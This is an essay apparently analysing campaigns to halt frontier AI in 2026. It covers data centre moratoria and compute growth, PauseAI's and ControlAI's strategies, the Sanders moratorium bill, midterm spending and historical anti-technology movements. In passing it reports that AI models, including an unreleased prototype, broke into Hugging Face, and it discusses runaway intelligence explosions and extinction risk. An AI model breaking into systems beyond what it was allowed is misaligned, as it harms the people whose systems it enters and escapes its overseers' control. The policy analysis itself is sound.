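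The extreme version of this possibility is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI researchers improve AI at a runaway pace using only existing chips. Whitfill and colleagues assume this will not happen. Ho thinks shortages of compute will probably prevent it, but he gives a 15% chance to something as drastic as a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency within a year. Halting construction would do little to stop runaway progress, which is the outcome many campaigners fear most.

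The effect of a complete freeze probably lies between the first and last rows of the table. Progress would slow by at least half, and perhaps by much more, unless AI researchers turned out to need far less compute than human researchers have needed.

### Getting round a halt without building

Many data centres would still open after a halt on new projects. They typically take 18 to 24 months to build, and many of those due in 2027 are already under construction. If a law let developers finish what they had started, compute would keep growing for a year or more.

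Companies could also move compute from customers to research. If Anthropic had done this with all its inference spending in 2025, its research compute would have risen by two-thirds, equivalent to five to six months of growth at the tripling rate. But it would have lost its revenue, so no company would go that far for long. The frontier companies also do not use most of the world's AI compute, and in a freeze they could outbid other users for it. A company that doubled its share would gain the equivalent of seven or eight months of growth, but this would work only once, as would moving compute from customers.

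OpenAI's experience suggests that such a shift could happen quickly. On 7 August 2026 it restricted work on a new model, Astra, because early tests suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, compute for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers offset about 85% of the drop by moving work to other models. A rule that restricts one use of compute without reducing the total mostly changes what researchers work on.

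Better chips would raise total computing power even without new buildings. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of Google AI chips shipped by Broadcom rose by about 65%, but their combined computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while compute grew 2.6 times. Owners of existing data centres could replace old chips with new ones if they had enough power and cooling. Senator Sanders's proposed moratorium would ban upgrades as well as construction, but most local moratoria cover only new applications.

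### Whether blocked projects move elsewhere

In *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, the blog Noahpinion argues that a few state bans would not affect AI progress, because a data centre in Texas serves as well as one in New York. Delays give developers good reason to move. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime, and finds that getting connected to power quickly matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. This applies to the choice of country as well as state.

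Developers usually apply in several regions at once and build on the most promising site, according to an analysis by the investment bank Goldman Sachs that appears in *Americans are rallying against data centers. Surprisingly few are actually getting built* (Goldman, 2026). When a town rejects one of these applications, the developer may lose little more than a backup site.

Even the Texas pause on grid approvals left room to move projects within the state, because it might not cover the about 50 counties outside the main grid's region (National Law Review, *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections*, 2026). The state's environmental agency resumed issuing permits on 16 November (National Law Review, *Texas Large Loads*), but by 28 November there was no public sign that the grid operator had resumed approving connections for large data centres.

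All this makes relocation likely, but there is little direct evidence that it has happened. Counts of cancelled projects don't show whether developers built them elsewhere. A better test is whether total construction nationwide has fallen, since a project that moves within the country leaves that total unchanged.

So far the total has barely changed. SemiAnalysis reviews each site dozens of times a year. Over six months, it changed its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 by only about 1% for data centres that the big technology companies build for themselves, and by less than 5% for those that other firms build and rent out. Any effect on earlier-stage projects would show up later. Goldman Sachs expects only about half of the capacity due by 2028 to open on time, compared with 72% in the past, but shortages as well as opposition contribute to these delays.

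Comparing the value of blocked projects with total spending overstates the effect of opposition. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) gives that figure for one quarter, alongside $745 billion of expected capital spending in 2026. At an annual rate, the blocked projects would equal more than a third of that spending, but the $68 billion includes projects that are only delayed, and a large project's price covers several years of spending. Many proposals were also never likely to go ahead. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor of real estate at Columbia Business School, calls two-thirds of the planned capacity "implausible".

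Electrical capacity is a better guide. The three projects that SemiAnalysis expects moratoria to delay total 2.3 gigawatts. *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping* (Davis and Olson, 2026) reports that the firm thinks the industry may add more than 50 gigawatts in 2027, though another published version of its forecast gives 38. Even if all three projects had been due that year, the moratoria would have delayed only about 5% or 6% of new American capacity. In the worked example, blocking that share slows the growth of compute by 3% or 4%, a delay of about two weeks in a year. The delay would be longer if it included projects that councils refused or developers abandoned, and shorter if any projects moved elsewhere.

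### The case against a construction moratorium

Some people who want superintelligence banned think a construction moratorium is the wrong approach. When Sanders announced his in March 2026, they objected that even if it passed, Congress would soon repeal it under pressure from the industry. They also argued that companies would use the pause to do better research on their existing machines and prepare power supplies for when building resumed. On this view, a year-long freeze might delay frontier AI by only a few months.

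The worked example gives a similar result. If compute stops growing for a year and then grows as before, the delay is six months when algorithms improve threefold a year regardless of compute, and four months when they improve tenfold. The delay is a full year only if algorithmic progress depends entirely on compute.

The critics also worry that a moratorium would associate them with other opponents of data centres. Many of these opponents care most about water and electricity, and some of their claims are weak. If the public came to see AI safety as part of left-wing environmentalism, Republicans might reject later proposals that would do more good, such as a treaty with international inspection of data centres. This worry had some basis. A reader of Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy* pointed out that the bill's findings open with warnings about job losses and existential risk, but the essay's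 author replied that Sanders's public statement had led with electricity costs, the environment and jobs.

Supporters of a moratorium reply that a Congress willing to ban construction would probably go further. They add that legislators could tighten the ban if companies found ways around it, and that other governments would see that the United States was serious. This is plausible if Congress acts because it fears superintelligence. If its concern is electricity bills, it would have no reason to restrict research on existing machines, and it might lift the ban once the companies agreed to pay for their own power.

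The critics also worry that American restraint would let China catch up. A construction freeze carries less of this risk than a halt to development, because American companies would keep the machines they have. Epoch AI estimates that one of Huawei's large data centres, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A short freeze would probably leave the United States ahead, though a long one might not.

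Even some critics of a moratorium accept that a delay of six to 12 months could be valuable if it pushed the most important decisions past the 2028 presidential election. Whether a moratorium is worth its political downsides therefore depends heavily on how people use the time.

### Stored-up progress

Opponents of a pause often warn of an "overhang", meaning unused gains that build up during the pause and arrive all at once when it ends. Suppose construction stops for two years while algorithms keep improving threefold a year. If companies then install all the missing compute within a year, along with that year's usual threefold growth, their compute will grow 27-fold. With another year of better algorithms, effective compute will grow 81-fold in 12 months instead of the usual ninefold. AI safety researchers and governments would have much less time to react to each new ability than if progress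 had been steady.

This is a drawback, but the example overstates it. A company can't order two years' worth of data centres and have them running within months. Very large ones take one to three years to build, according to Epoch AI, although xAI built the first Colossus in 122 days. Manufacturers would also have less reason to expand their chip factories during a long freeze, so there might be no stockpile of chips when it ended. And if progress in algorithms depends on compute for experiments, algorithms would have improved less during the freeze.

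At worst, the sudden jump would return AI to where it would have been without the freeze, and the world would still have had two years of weaker systems. If researchers made progress on alignment in that time, the rebound would be less dangerous than the original path. Otherwise, the world would face the same systems with less warning. A law could reduce the jump by lifting the freeze in stages, for example by capping how much capacity companies could add each year.

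### The cost of delay

Another objection is that delay kills people. If advanced AI could cure major diseases, the people who die of them during a freeze might otherwise have lived. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, for illustration, that a safe superintelligence would prevent a third of those deaths. Delaying it by a year would then lead to 20 million more deaths.

But an unsafe superintelligence might kill about eight billion people. Cutting the risk of extinction by a quarter of a percentage point would save 20 million lives on average. A one-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by that much, even without counting people not yet born.

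Delay can be worthwhile even if it makes AI no safer. If superintelligence is going to kill everyone, a year's delay gives eight billion people one more year of life each. If it is safe and would have given another 30 years to each of the 20 million people who die during the delay, the delay loses 600 million years of life. Delay then saves more years than it loses when the chance of extinction is above about 7%, which falls between the median (5%) and the mean (14%) of the AI researchers' estimates that PauseAI reports. If superintelligence would extend those lives by 300 years instead, the threshold rises to about 43%. People who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about delay because they expect different benefits.

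Both calculations concern superintelligence, but a construction freeze would also affect ordinary uses of AI. The Sanders bill would cover centres that operate AI models at scale as well as those that develop them, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. Compute would become scarce and more expensive, and hospitals and university laboratories would have to compete for it with frontier companies that could pay more. The blog Noahpinion, which favours some limits on AI's use of resources in the long run, says a nationwide ban would remove the main source of American economic growth and damage people's retirement savings. A limit on the largest training runs would spare most ordinary users, but a planning board can't impose one.

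## How public pressure reaches government

People who want frontier AI stopped need a law or a treaty, and majority support often fails to produce either.

### Why majorities lose

Voters first have to care about an issue enough to reward or punish politicians for it, and organised groups have to make that concern visible through letters, meetings and endorsements. Politicians have to decide that acting is safer than waiting, even though opponents may spend heavily against them. Somebody then has to write a bill and get it through committees and both houses of Congress, and the president has to sign it.

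A majority can lose at the first step if its opponents care more about the issue. Suppose a district has 300,000 voters, of whom 60% want frontier AI halted and 20% don't. One in 200 supporters of a halt would change their vote over the issue. One in 20 opponents would, since some work in the industry or expect a data centre to pay for their schools. Backing the halt would gain the district's representative 900 votes and lose her 3,000, so she votes with the minority.

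In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion on 1,779 proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002 with what the government did. When about 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only 43% of the time. Average citizens' views seemed to have almost no influence once the study accounted for the views of the rich and of interest groups. Other political scientists objected that middle-income and rich Americans agreed about roughly nine in ten of the proposals, which leaves few cases for telling their influence apart but doesn't affect the 43% figure.

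Senate rules can block a policy that even larger majorities support. In 2013 about nine in ten Americans wanted background checks on more gun sales, and 54 senators voted for them, but the proposal needed 60 votes.

### PauseAI and the missing constituency

PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023 and Maxime Fournes now runs, explains its strategy with the example of an imaginary member of the European Parliament. She hears a briefing on catastrophic risk, more or less believes it, and does nothing. Acting would mean fighting an industry that her government is courting, and she tells herself that if the matter were important, her constituents would be writing to her. PauseAI's leaders say they encountered a real example at a conference they held at the European Parliament in February 2026, where one member of the parliament, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with them but asked for more public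 support.

PauseAI therefore tries to build a constituency of voters whom politicians can see and count. Its leaders think an international pause needs a public mandate, agreement among experts and other elites, political will in several major powers, a treaty ready to sign, and an organisation that can act quickly when a crisis makes politicians receptive. The group leaves the expert consensus and the treaty to scientists and policy groups, and works on the rest. On this theory, letters to politicians don't have to be eloquent, because their effect depends on how many people take the trouble to write.

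Politicians may now hear very little from constituents about AI. When one volunteer first met with a politician's staff in Australia, the staff claimed that no constituent had ever raised AI with them, although surveys showed that most people were worried about it. In Tasmania, a single letter was enough to get a meeting. When almost nobody writes, one letter can matter far more than one extra person at a march.

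Governments sometimes act without a constituency. PauseAI's leaders concede that countries agreed to restrict human cloning without one, but argue that companies and governments have much stronger reasons to keep developing AI.

By mid-2026 PauseAI had groups in more than 15 countries and thousands of supporters and volunteers, and had spent less than $600,000 since it began. It had run one campaign across 12 national groups. After Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first letting the UK's AI Security Institute test it, PauseAI's British branch sent an open letter signed by 60 politicians to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. A couple of months later, the institute got early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may have helped, though Google may have planned to give the institute access anyway. As of mid-2026, PauseAI's money was due to run out in October, and a new donation was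 expected to fund about two more months.

### Briefing legislators directly

ControlAI, another campaign group, focuses less on the public and more on politicians. Its staff member Leticia García Martínez briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had publicly backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI says ControlAI's budget is about ten times its own.

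These numbers show that many legislators will agree when someone explains the danger to them in person. But the signatures did not produce a law, which gives some support to PauseAI's theory. PauseAI (2026) complained in February 2026 that the British government had not even held a consultation. A legislator risks little by signing a statement, but voting against her own party can end her career. More than 1,300 members of the two houses of Parliament had also not signed. PauseAI regards the two methods as complementary, because politicians learn from a briefing what to do, and many letters from the public make it safer for them to do it.

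### The London march and its critics

PauseAI's British branch organised its march of 28 February 2026 with Pull the Plug. Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who had helped start Extinction Rebellion, had founded Pull the Plug only a few months earlier. The group focuses on the harm that current AI products do, and wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI should develop. The marchers called on the heads of the leading AI companies to publicly support a pause.

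Many of the marchers had other concerns. Transformer reports that they often mentioned water and data centres, and that three authors and illustrators of picture books had come because AI was copying artists' work. One speaker, who had won a court case against Apple, hardly mentioned AI.

The day ended with an assembly where people discussed their fears in small groups. PauseAI later said that people who had come because of AI's present harms came to agree there on demanding a pause. One attendee disputes this, recalling that each table only listed its worries and that the organisers had chosen the demand before the march. If so, the coalition had agreed only on a slogan, and nobody knows how many of the marchers would turn out for a pause that did nothing about copyright.

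Some people who take AI risk seriously think the whole approach is mistaken. They argue that PauseAI has borrowed climate protesters' tactics without having a scientific consensus behind it, as if Extinction Rebellion had protested in the mid-19th century. They also think coalitions will pull the movement towards the wrong targets. Restrictions on image generators would please artists without reducing the risk of extinction. Strict copyright rules could even give the largest companies an advantage over independent researchers, who can't afford licences.

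PauseAI's defenders answer that a better comparison is the late 1980s, when the climate scientist James Hansen had warned the US Senate about global warming but most governments had yet to act. They add that campaigners help to create a consensus, and that no other industry could operate with even a 1% chance of killing everyone. This reply is fair, because although AI researchers don't agree that catastrophe is likely, their median estimate of 5% is high enough to justify a protest. The defenders are less convincing when they say a pause would help everyone with a complaint against AI, since a limit on training larger models would leave today's image generators running.

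Another worry is that more skilled political operators will use the anger the movement stirs up for their own ends. In the United States, Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to restrain the railways, but by some accounts the railways came to use it against their competitors. The leading AI companies might similarly form a safety consortium that stopped everyone's research except their own. PauseAI hopes to prevent this by making one specific demand that is hard to water down and by keeping the right to withdraw its name from branches that stray, though it would still have no control over what legislators write.

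### The moratorium bill

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez's moratorium bill reflects a similar mix of motives. The Senate version of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* opens with ten warnings, mostly from business leaders. Six are at least partly about AI replacing workers. Only one, Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe people out, mentions extinction outright.

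The ban would cover any site that develops or runs AI models at scale, as well as any site above 20 megawatts with the dense racks or liquid cooling typical of AI chips. It would last until Congress expressly ended it and passed laws that met three sets of conditions:

- The federal government would have to approve AI products before their release.
- Workers would have to share in the gains from AI, and policies would have to prevent it from displacing them.
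- New data centres could not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or take subsidies, and would need union labour and the consent of the communities they affected.

The bill would also ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, which partly answers the objection that companies would build abroad instead.

For someone worried about extinction, these conditions leave a large gap, because approval would apply only to products before their release. A company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without approval. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype. The condition about jobs, by contrast, is so demanding that the moratorium might never end if Congress took it literally.

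Sen. Bernie Sanders told reporters in March that AI was an existential threat to the human race, according to NOTUS's *Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez Want to Halt Data Center Production*. His office listed "the future of humanity" among the things the safeguards should protect. When Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version of the bill in June, her office published a nearly identical list with "long-term economic and social stability" in place of that phrase (*Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). She still spoke of existential harm to society. In November, Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine talked about energy prices, the grid, and dirty air and water at a press conference for the bill hosted by the environmental group Food & Water Watch, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*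 (2026).

Neither house has voted on the bill, which will lapse when this Congress ends in January. If the sponsors reintroduce it, its prospects should improve. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that has been considering it, wants a national moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). So does Jim McGovern, the senior Democrat on the committee that controls which bills reach the House floor. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, called for a moratorium after his party's losses in November. But most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea in March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). The Democratic senator John Fetterman said he refused to help hand the lead in AI to China.

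### The president's signature

In a phone call that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, played to a conference audience, Donald Trump also suggested that slowing American companies would help China, and he called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax", The Indian Express reports.

Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of each house, which means 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. With 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, the Democrats would need 31 Republican representatives, 11 Republican senators and all of their own members, including Fetterman. Even a bill Trump was willing to sign would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, including at least four Republicans.

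Trump is much more accommodating about electricity. In March he reached an agreement with large technology companies to shield consumers from the energy costs of AI, according to WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze*. He also said he would have signed a Republican bill to make these companies pay for the power generation and infrastructure their data centres need. Opponents blocked it in the Senate, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

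### Money and the midterms

The AI industry prepared for the 2026 elections by copying what cryptocurrency companies did in 2024: collecting so much money that politicians would be afraid to cross them. Leading the Future, a super PAC, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. By October 2026, Leading the Future was reporting a quarter with no new donations (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

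Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, puts election spending by industry-backed AI groups at $27.9 million and spending by groups that favour regulation at $44.4 million. Groups that favour regulation also receive industry money, and Anthropic alone gave $40 million to an organisation in the largest pro-regulation network. Both figures leave out much larger donations from people in technology. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, who lost nearly all the statewide races.

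Money didn't reliably win elections for either side. Leading the Future's network lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. Supporters of regulation spent $19 million backing Alex Bores, a New York politician, but he lost a Democratic primary in June to an opponent whose industry allies had spent $8 million, according to Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026). November was a weak test of the industry's influence. The two biggest AI networks put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

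Two polls give very different impressions of how much voters cared about AI. In an NBC exit poll, 56% said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that AI came last, with 1%, when the Republican firm Cygnal asked what drove people's votes. The polls can both be right, because a voter can call many issues major but choose only one as the most important. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #85* that more people cited corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran than cited AI. Two populist groups that campaign against the industry's influence targeted 11 candidates, all of whom lost, but most were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

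Politicians respond both to what moved voters and to what they think moved voters. Ynet reports that no Democratic campaign advert mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, while 659 did in this election cycle. *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, reports that Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia warned in his victory speech that AI risked human extinction.

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests, but expects Congress to pass a strong AI law in the first few months of 2027. The law would require testing and approval of the most powerful models, and Hashim thinks Trump might sign it after his party's heavy election defeat. This seems optimistic, since Trump was still calling the danger a hoax in the autumn. Even if Hashim is right, the law would regulate frontier development rather than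 stop it.

### Asking a court instead

A group can sue without majority support or anyone else's signature. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

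California's main law of this kind lets a judge order a company to stop an unfair practice, which is the remedy the non-profits want. But since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which is hard when the main harm is a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Non-profits can sometimes meet this test by showing that they diverted staff time to fighting the practice, as California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023. A judge may still be reluctant to halt a national industry under a state business law while Congress is debating what to do. In the discussion Mills reports on, Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said that existing liability law could address some specific harms from AI but would be inadequate for existential risk. The case could help campaigners even if they lose, because a court might make the companies hand over internal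 documents about the danger.

### What the alliance would settle for

People who worry about electricity bills, jobs, children or extinction can all support a moratorium, but they need different things from it. The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that a coalition demanding accountability is different from one prepared to halt construction nationally. Local votes against data centres don't show which kind of coalition this is. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) defends the right of communities to reject data centres but objects to Sanders citing their votes to argue for a national ban. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic candidates, also opposes a national ban, because some places want the investment.

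A mixed alliance is also easy to break up. Suppose a halt needs the support of 60% of voters and has 65%: 25 points from people worried about bills, 20 from those worried about jobs, and 10 each from those worried about children and extinction. If a law on electricity prices satisfies half of the first group, support falls to 52.5% and the halt fails, even though the other groups have gained nothing. Opponents of a halt need to satisfy only enough of the people whose concerns are easiest to address.

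Cheaper electricity is the obvious offer, and several politicians who support moratoria have more or less said they would settle for it. Hawley has sponsored a bill that would make data centres supply their own power. Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia wants a statewide moratorium but would lift it for projects that don't raise bills, cause pollution or involve secret deals with developers. A data centre that met all his conditions could still be used to train a superintelligence.

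People worried about jobs are harder to satisfy with concessions than residents worried about a data centre's noise and its effect on their bills. Job losses would come from what the models can do, so a worker who fears for her career has a reason to want AI to improve more slowly, wherever the data centres are. Politicians also have less to offer her. Mamo heard from anxious young union members in Michigan, and he admits that there isn't yet a robust policy response. Workers are therefore probably better allies than residents for people who fear extinction. But workers might also settle, perhaps for a share of the profits, which would do nothing to prevent loss of control. Sanders, for example, has proposed a public fund that would own part of the large AI companies and pay every American a $1,000 dividend.

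The moratorium bill partly guards against separate deals, since construction could not resume until Congress had met every condition. However, a later Congress could repeal the moratorium once enough of its members were satisfied. Some on the left already favour an alternative to a moratorium. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* argues for democratic oversight of AI, and calls a moratorium a strategic blunder that would probably concentrate wealth further.

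PauseAI has the same difficulty within its own ranks. One of its Australian directors estimates that about half of new members are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. The branch still makes extinction its main message to politicians. This is sensible, because a larger membership helps the branch get meetings, and those who attend can ask for something that lower bills wouldn't provide.

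The alliance will probably get help with electricity costs before anything else, since it is cheap and Trump has said he would sign a law on it. Compulsory testing and approval of the most powerful models is a more valuable goal for people who fear extinction, and their allies have little reason to oppose it. If the law required approval before companies used a model internally, a regulator could refuse any model its makers couldn't show to be safe, which might amount to a halt. To get a law that strong, people who fear extinction would need enough votes of their own to make politicians afraid to settle without them.

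## What earlier movements against a technology achieved

A movement against AI would not be the first to try to stop something that rich companies or powerful governments wanted. Four earlier attempts had different results. Protesters kept genetically modified crops out of most European fields, and Germany eventually closed all its nuclear power plants. American campaigners failed to freeze the nuclear arms race. Biologists paused some of their own experiments for about seven months, then resumed them.

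### Genetically modified crops in Europe

In the mid-1980s most Europeans knew little about genetic modification, which means changing an organism's genes directly, often by adding genes from another species. A decade later, campaigners were trying to get genetically modified (GM) crops out of Europe's fields and shops. They faced companies such as Monsanto. The industry's worldwide sales of GM seed grew from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999.

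Two events that had little to do with crops helped the campaigners. In March 1996 the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease, after years of assurances that beef was safe. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. GM crops were reaching Europe at about the same time, and newspapers began to cover them more often and more critically. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 33% to 51% in Britain, from 46% to 65% in France and from 51% to 81% in Greece.

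The protests were small. One group, dressed as superheroes, took over Monsanto's headquarters, and others tore up experimental fields. Friends of the Earth leafleted supermarkets. The British chain Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and its main competitors had followed by the spring of 1999. The campaigners also had allies in government, including Green parties. From 1997 several countries banned crops that the European Union had approved, and in June 1999 five governments said they would block new approvals. The EU approved no new GM crop between October 1998 and May 2004.

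Approvals then resumed, but few European farmers grew GM crops. In 2018 they planted about 0.1 million hectares, against more than 70 million in the United States. Europe still imports large amounts of GM soya to feed its livestock. Most scientists who study GM crops consider them safe, so a movement can evidently stop a technology even if it is wrong about the risks.

### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign was far larger. In 1980 the American arms researcher Randall Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, provided that each could verify that the other had stopped. In June 1982 as many as a million people rallied for disarmament in New York's Central Park. That autumn, voters in nine of the ten states with a freeze measure on the ballot approved it.

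President Ronald Reagan opposed a nuclear freeze, arguing that it would lock in a Soviet advantage. The House of Representatives passed a weakened version in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected the freeze in October. A year later Reagan won 49 states against an opponent who supported the freeze.

The campaign may still have contributed to a 1987 treaty in which Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to eliminate all their countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew. Some historians think public pressure pushed Reagan towards negotiation, while others credit Gorbachev or Reagan's own horror of nuclear war. The group Irreplaceable modelled December's campaign against frontier AI on the freeze movement, which won most of its votes but did not get what it asked for.

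### Nuclear power in Germany

German opposition to nuclear power began much as opposition to data centres has, with local people objecting to a particular project. In February 1975 residents of Wyhl, a village in the wine country near the French border, occupied the site of a planned reactor. Many were winegrowers who feared that steam from the cooling towers would harm their grapes. The plant was never built. Elsewhere the movement often lost. In 1981 as many as 100,000 people demonstrated against a reactor at Brokdorf, near Hamburg, but it opened in 1986, a few months after the Chernobyl disaster.

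Meanwhile, opponents of nuclear power had helped found the Green Party, which entered the national parliament in 1983. After Chernobyl the Social Democrats, one of the two main parties, turned against nuclear power too. The two parties governed together from 1998, and agreed with the power companies in 2000 to phase the plants out. Angela Merkel's government extended the plants' operating lives in 2010, then reversed that decision within days of the Fukushima disaster in March 2011. About 250,000 people marched that month, and Merkel's party lost Baden-Württemberg, the state that includes Wyhl, after governing it for 58 years. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023.

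This victory has lasted, but it came 48 years after the occupation at Wyhl. A movement that shares Jacob Coxon's fear of extinction within the decade would need to win much sooner.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

The quickest success of the four involved hardly any public pressure. In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a type of bacteria that lives in the human gut, and colleagues warned him that the bacteria might escape. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking biologists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until they understood the risks better. As far as anyone knows, all biologists complied.

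About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with safety rules that became stricter as an experiment became more dangerous. The American government adopted similar rules in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, after the feared accidents did not happen. The public intervened once, in 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for about seven months, until a panel of ordinary residents recommended letting them continue with extra precautions.

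Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Asilomar as a success, but argues that commercial rivals seldom show the restraint that scientific rivals sometimes can. It gives the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus. In 1974 nobody had a recombinant DNA product to sell, so the pause delayed academic papers more than profits. The pause also did not stop the Soviet Union from secretly beginning to use genetic engineering to develop biological weapons.

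### Which conditions AI meets

People who compare such cases have suggested six conditions that help a movement stop a technology: an event draws attention to the danger, the movement has a visible target, people can use something else instead, campaigners need to win over only a few decision-makers, powerful people disagree with each other, and the technology has little military value.

| Condition | GM crops | Nuclear freeze | German nuclear power | Recombinant DNA | Frontier AI |
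|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | BSE, Dolly | Reagan's arms build-up | Chernobyl, Fukushima | Berg's planned experiment | Hugging Face break-in |
| Visible target | Food in shops | Missiles, mostly hidden | Power plants | Few outside science | Data centres |
| Substitutes | Ordinary crops | Existing weapons | Coal, gas, renewables | Other experiments | Today's models |
| Few decision points | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
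| Elite division | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limited military value | Yes | No | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Result | Few crops grown | No freeze | All plants closed | Seven-month pause | Undecided |

AI has had triggering events, and data centres are highly visible targets. Elites are divided too, since researchers at the leading companies have joined senators in warning of extinction. Today's models would be only a partial substitute during a halt, because people could keep using them but would give up whatever better ones might have done for them.

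A movement to stop AI fails the remaining two conditions, as the freeze did. A lasting halt to frontier AI would need the agreement of Congress, the president and at least one foreign government. In the EU in 1999, five governments could stop approvals by refusing to cooperate. Trump also talks about winning the race to superintelligence much as governments once talked about missiles.

Four cases are too few to show which conditions matter most, especially since people drew up the list of conditions with cases like these in mind. A trigger alone is clearly not enough, because France still gets most of its electricity from nuclear power despite the same two disasters. But the resemblance between the freeze and a movement against AI is discouraging. Such a movement could gather a million people in Central Park and still achieve no more than the freeze did.

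### The argument from crops to AI

Some campaigners think GM crops are a better guide. They first made the comparison in detail in 2023, when protests against AI had just begun. Like AI, GM crops were a new and profitable technology backed by powerful companies, and no disaster had shown that they were dangerous. Yet a few small protests, helped by unplanned events, reversed public opinion and policy in about three years. Americans already worried about AI, and AI companies seemed to be lobbying less than the biotechnology industry, which spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. The campaigners' main disadvantage was a lack of political allies, so even they expected an American pause to be difficult in the short run.

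Some of this has proved right. The allies have appeared, with Sanders and Hawley both calling for a moratorium on data centres. The crop protests also suggest that a trigger need not have much to do with the danger campaigners care about most. A cyberattack, for example, can alarm people who don't believe AI could cause extinction. ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues:' Protesters March Against AI In London* (2026) reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for urgent regulation of AI after an AI-enabled cyberattack on the government department that pays benefits and pensions.

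The advantage in lobbying has gone, however, now that the AI industry has well-funded super PACs. The industry's expected capital spending in 2026 is over 300 times what the world spent on GM seed in 1999. Shoppers had little reason to miss GM food, which saved them a little money at best, whereas most people who use chatbots find them helpful. Supermarkets could also drop GM ingredients at almost no cost, but no retailer has the same power over frontier AI.

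A deeper problem with the comparison is that the crop campaigners could succeed one country at a time. They never stopped the technology worldwide, but when France banned a GM maize, French fields were free of it, which was much of what the campaigners wanted. If France banned the training of frontier models, its people would be just as exposed to a superintelligence built in Texas.

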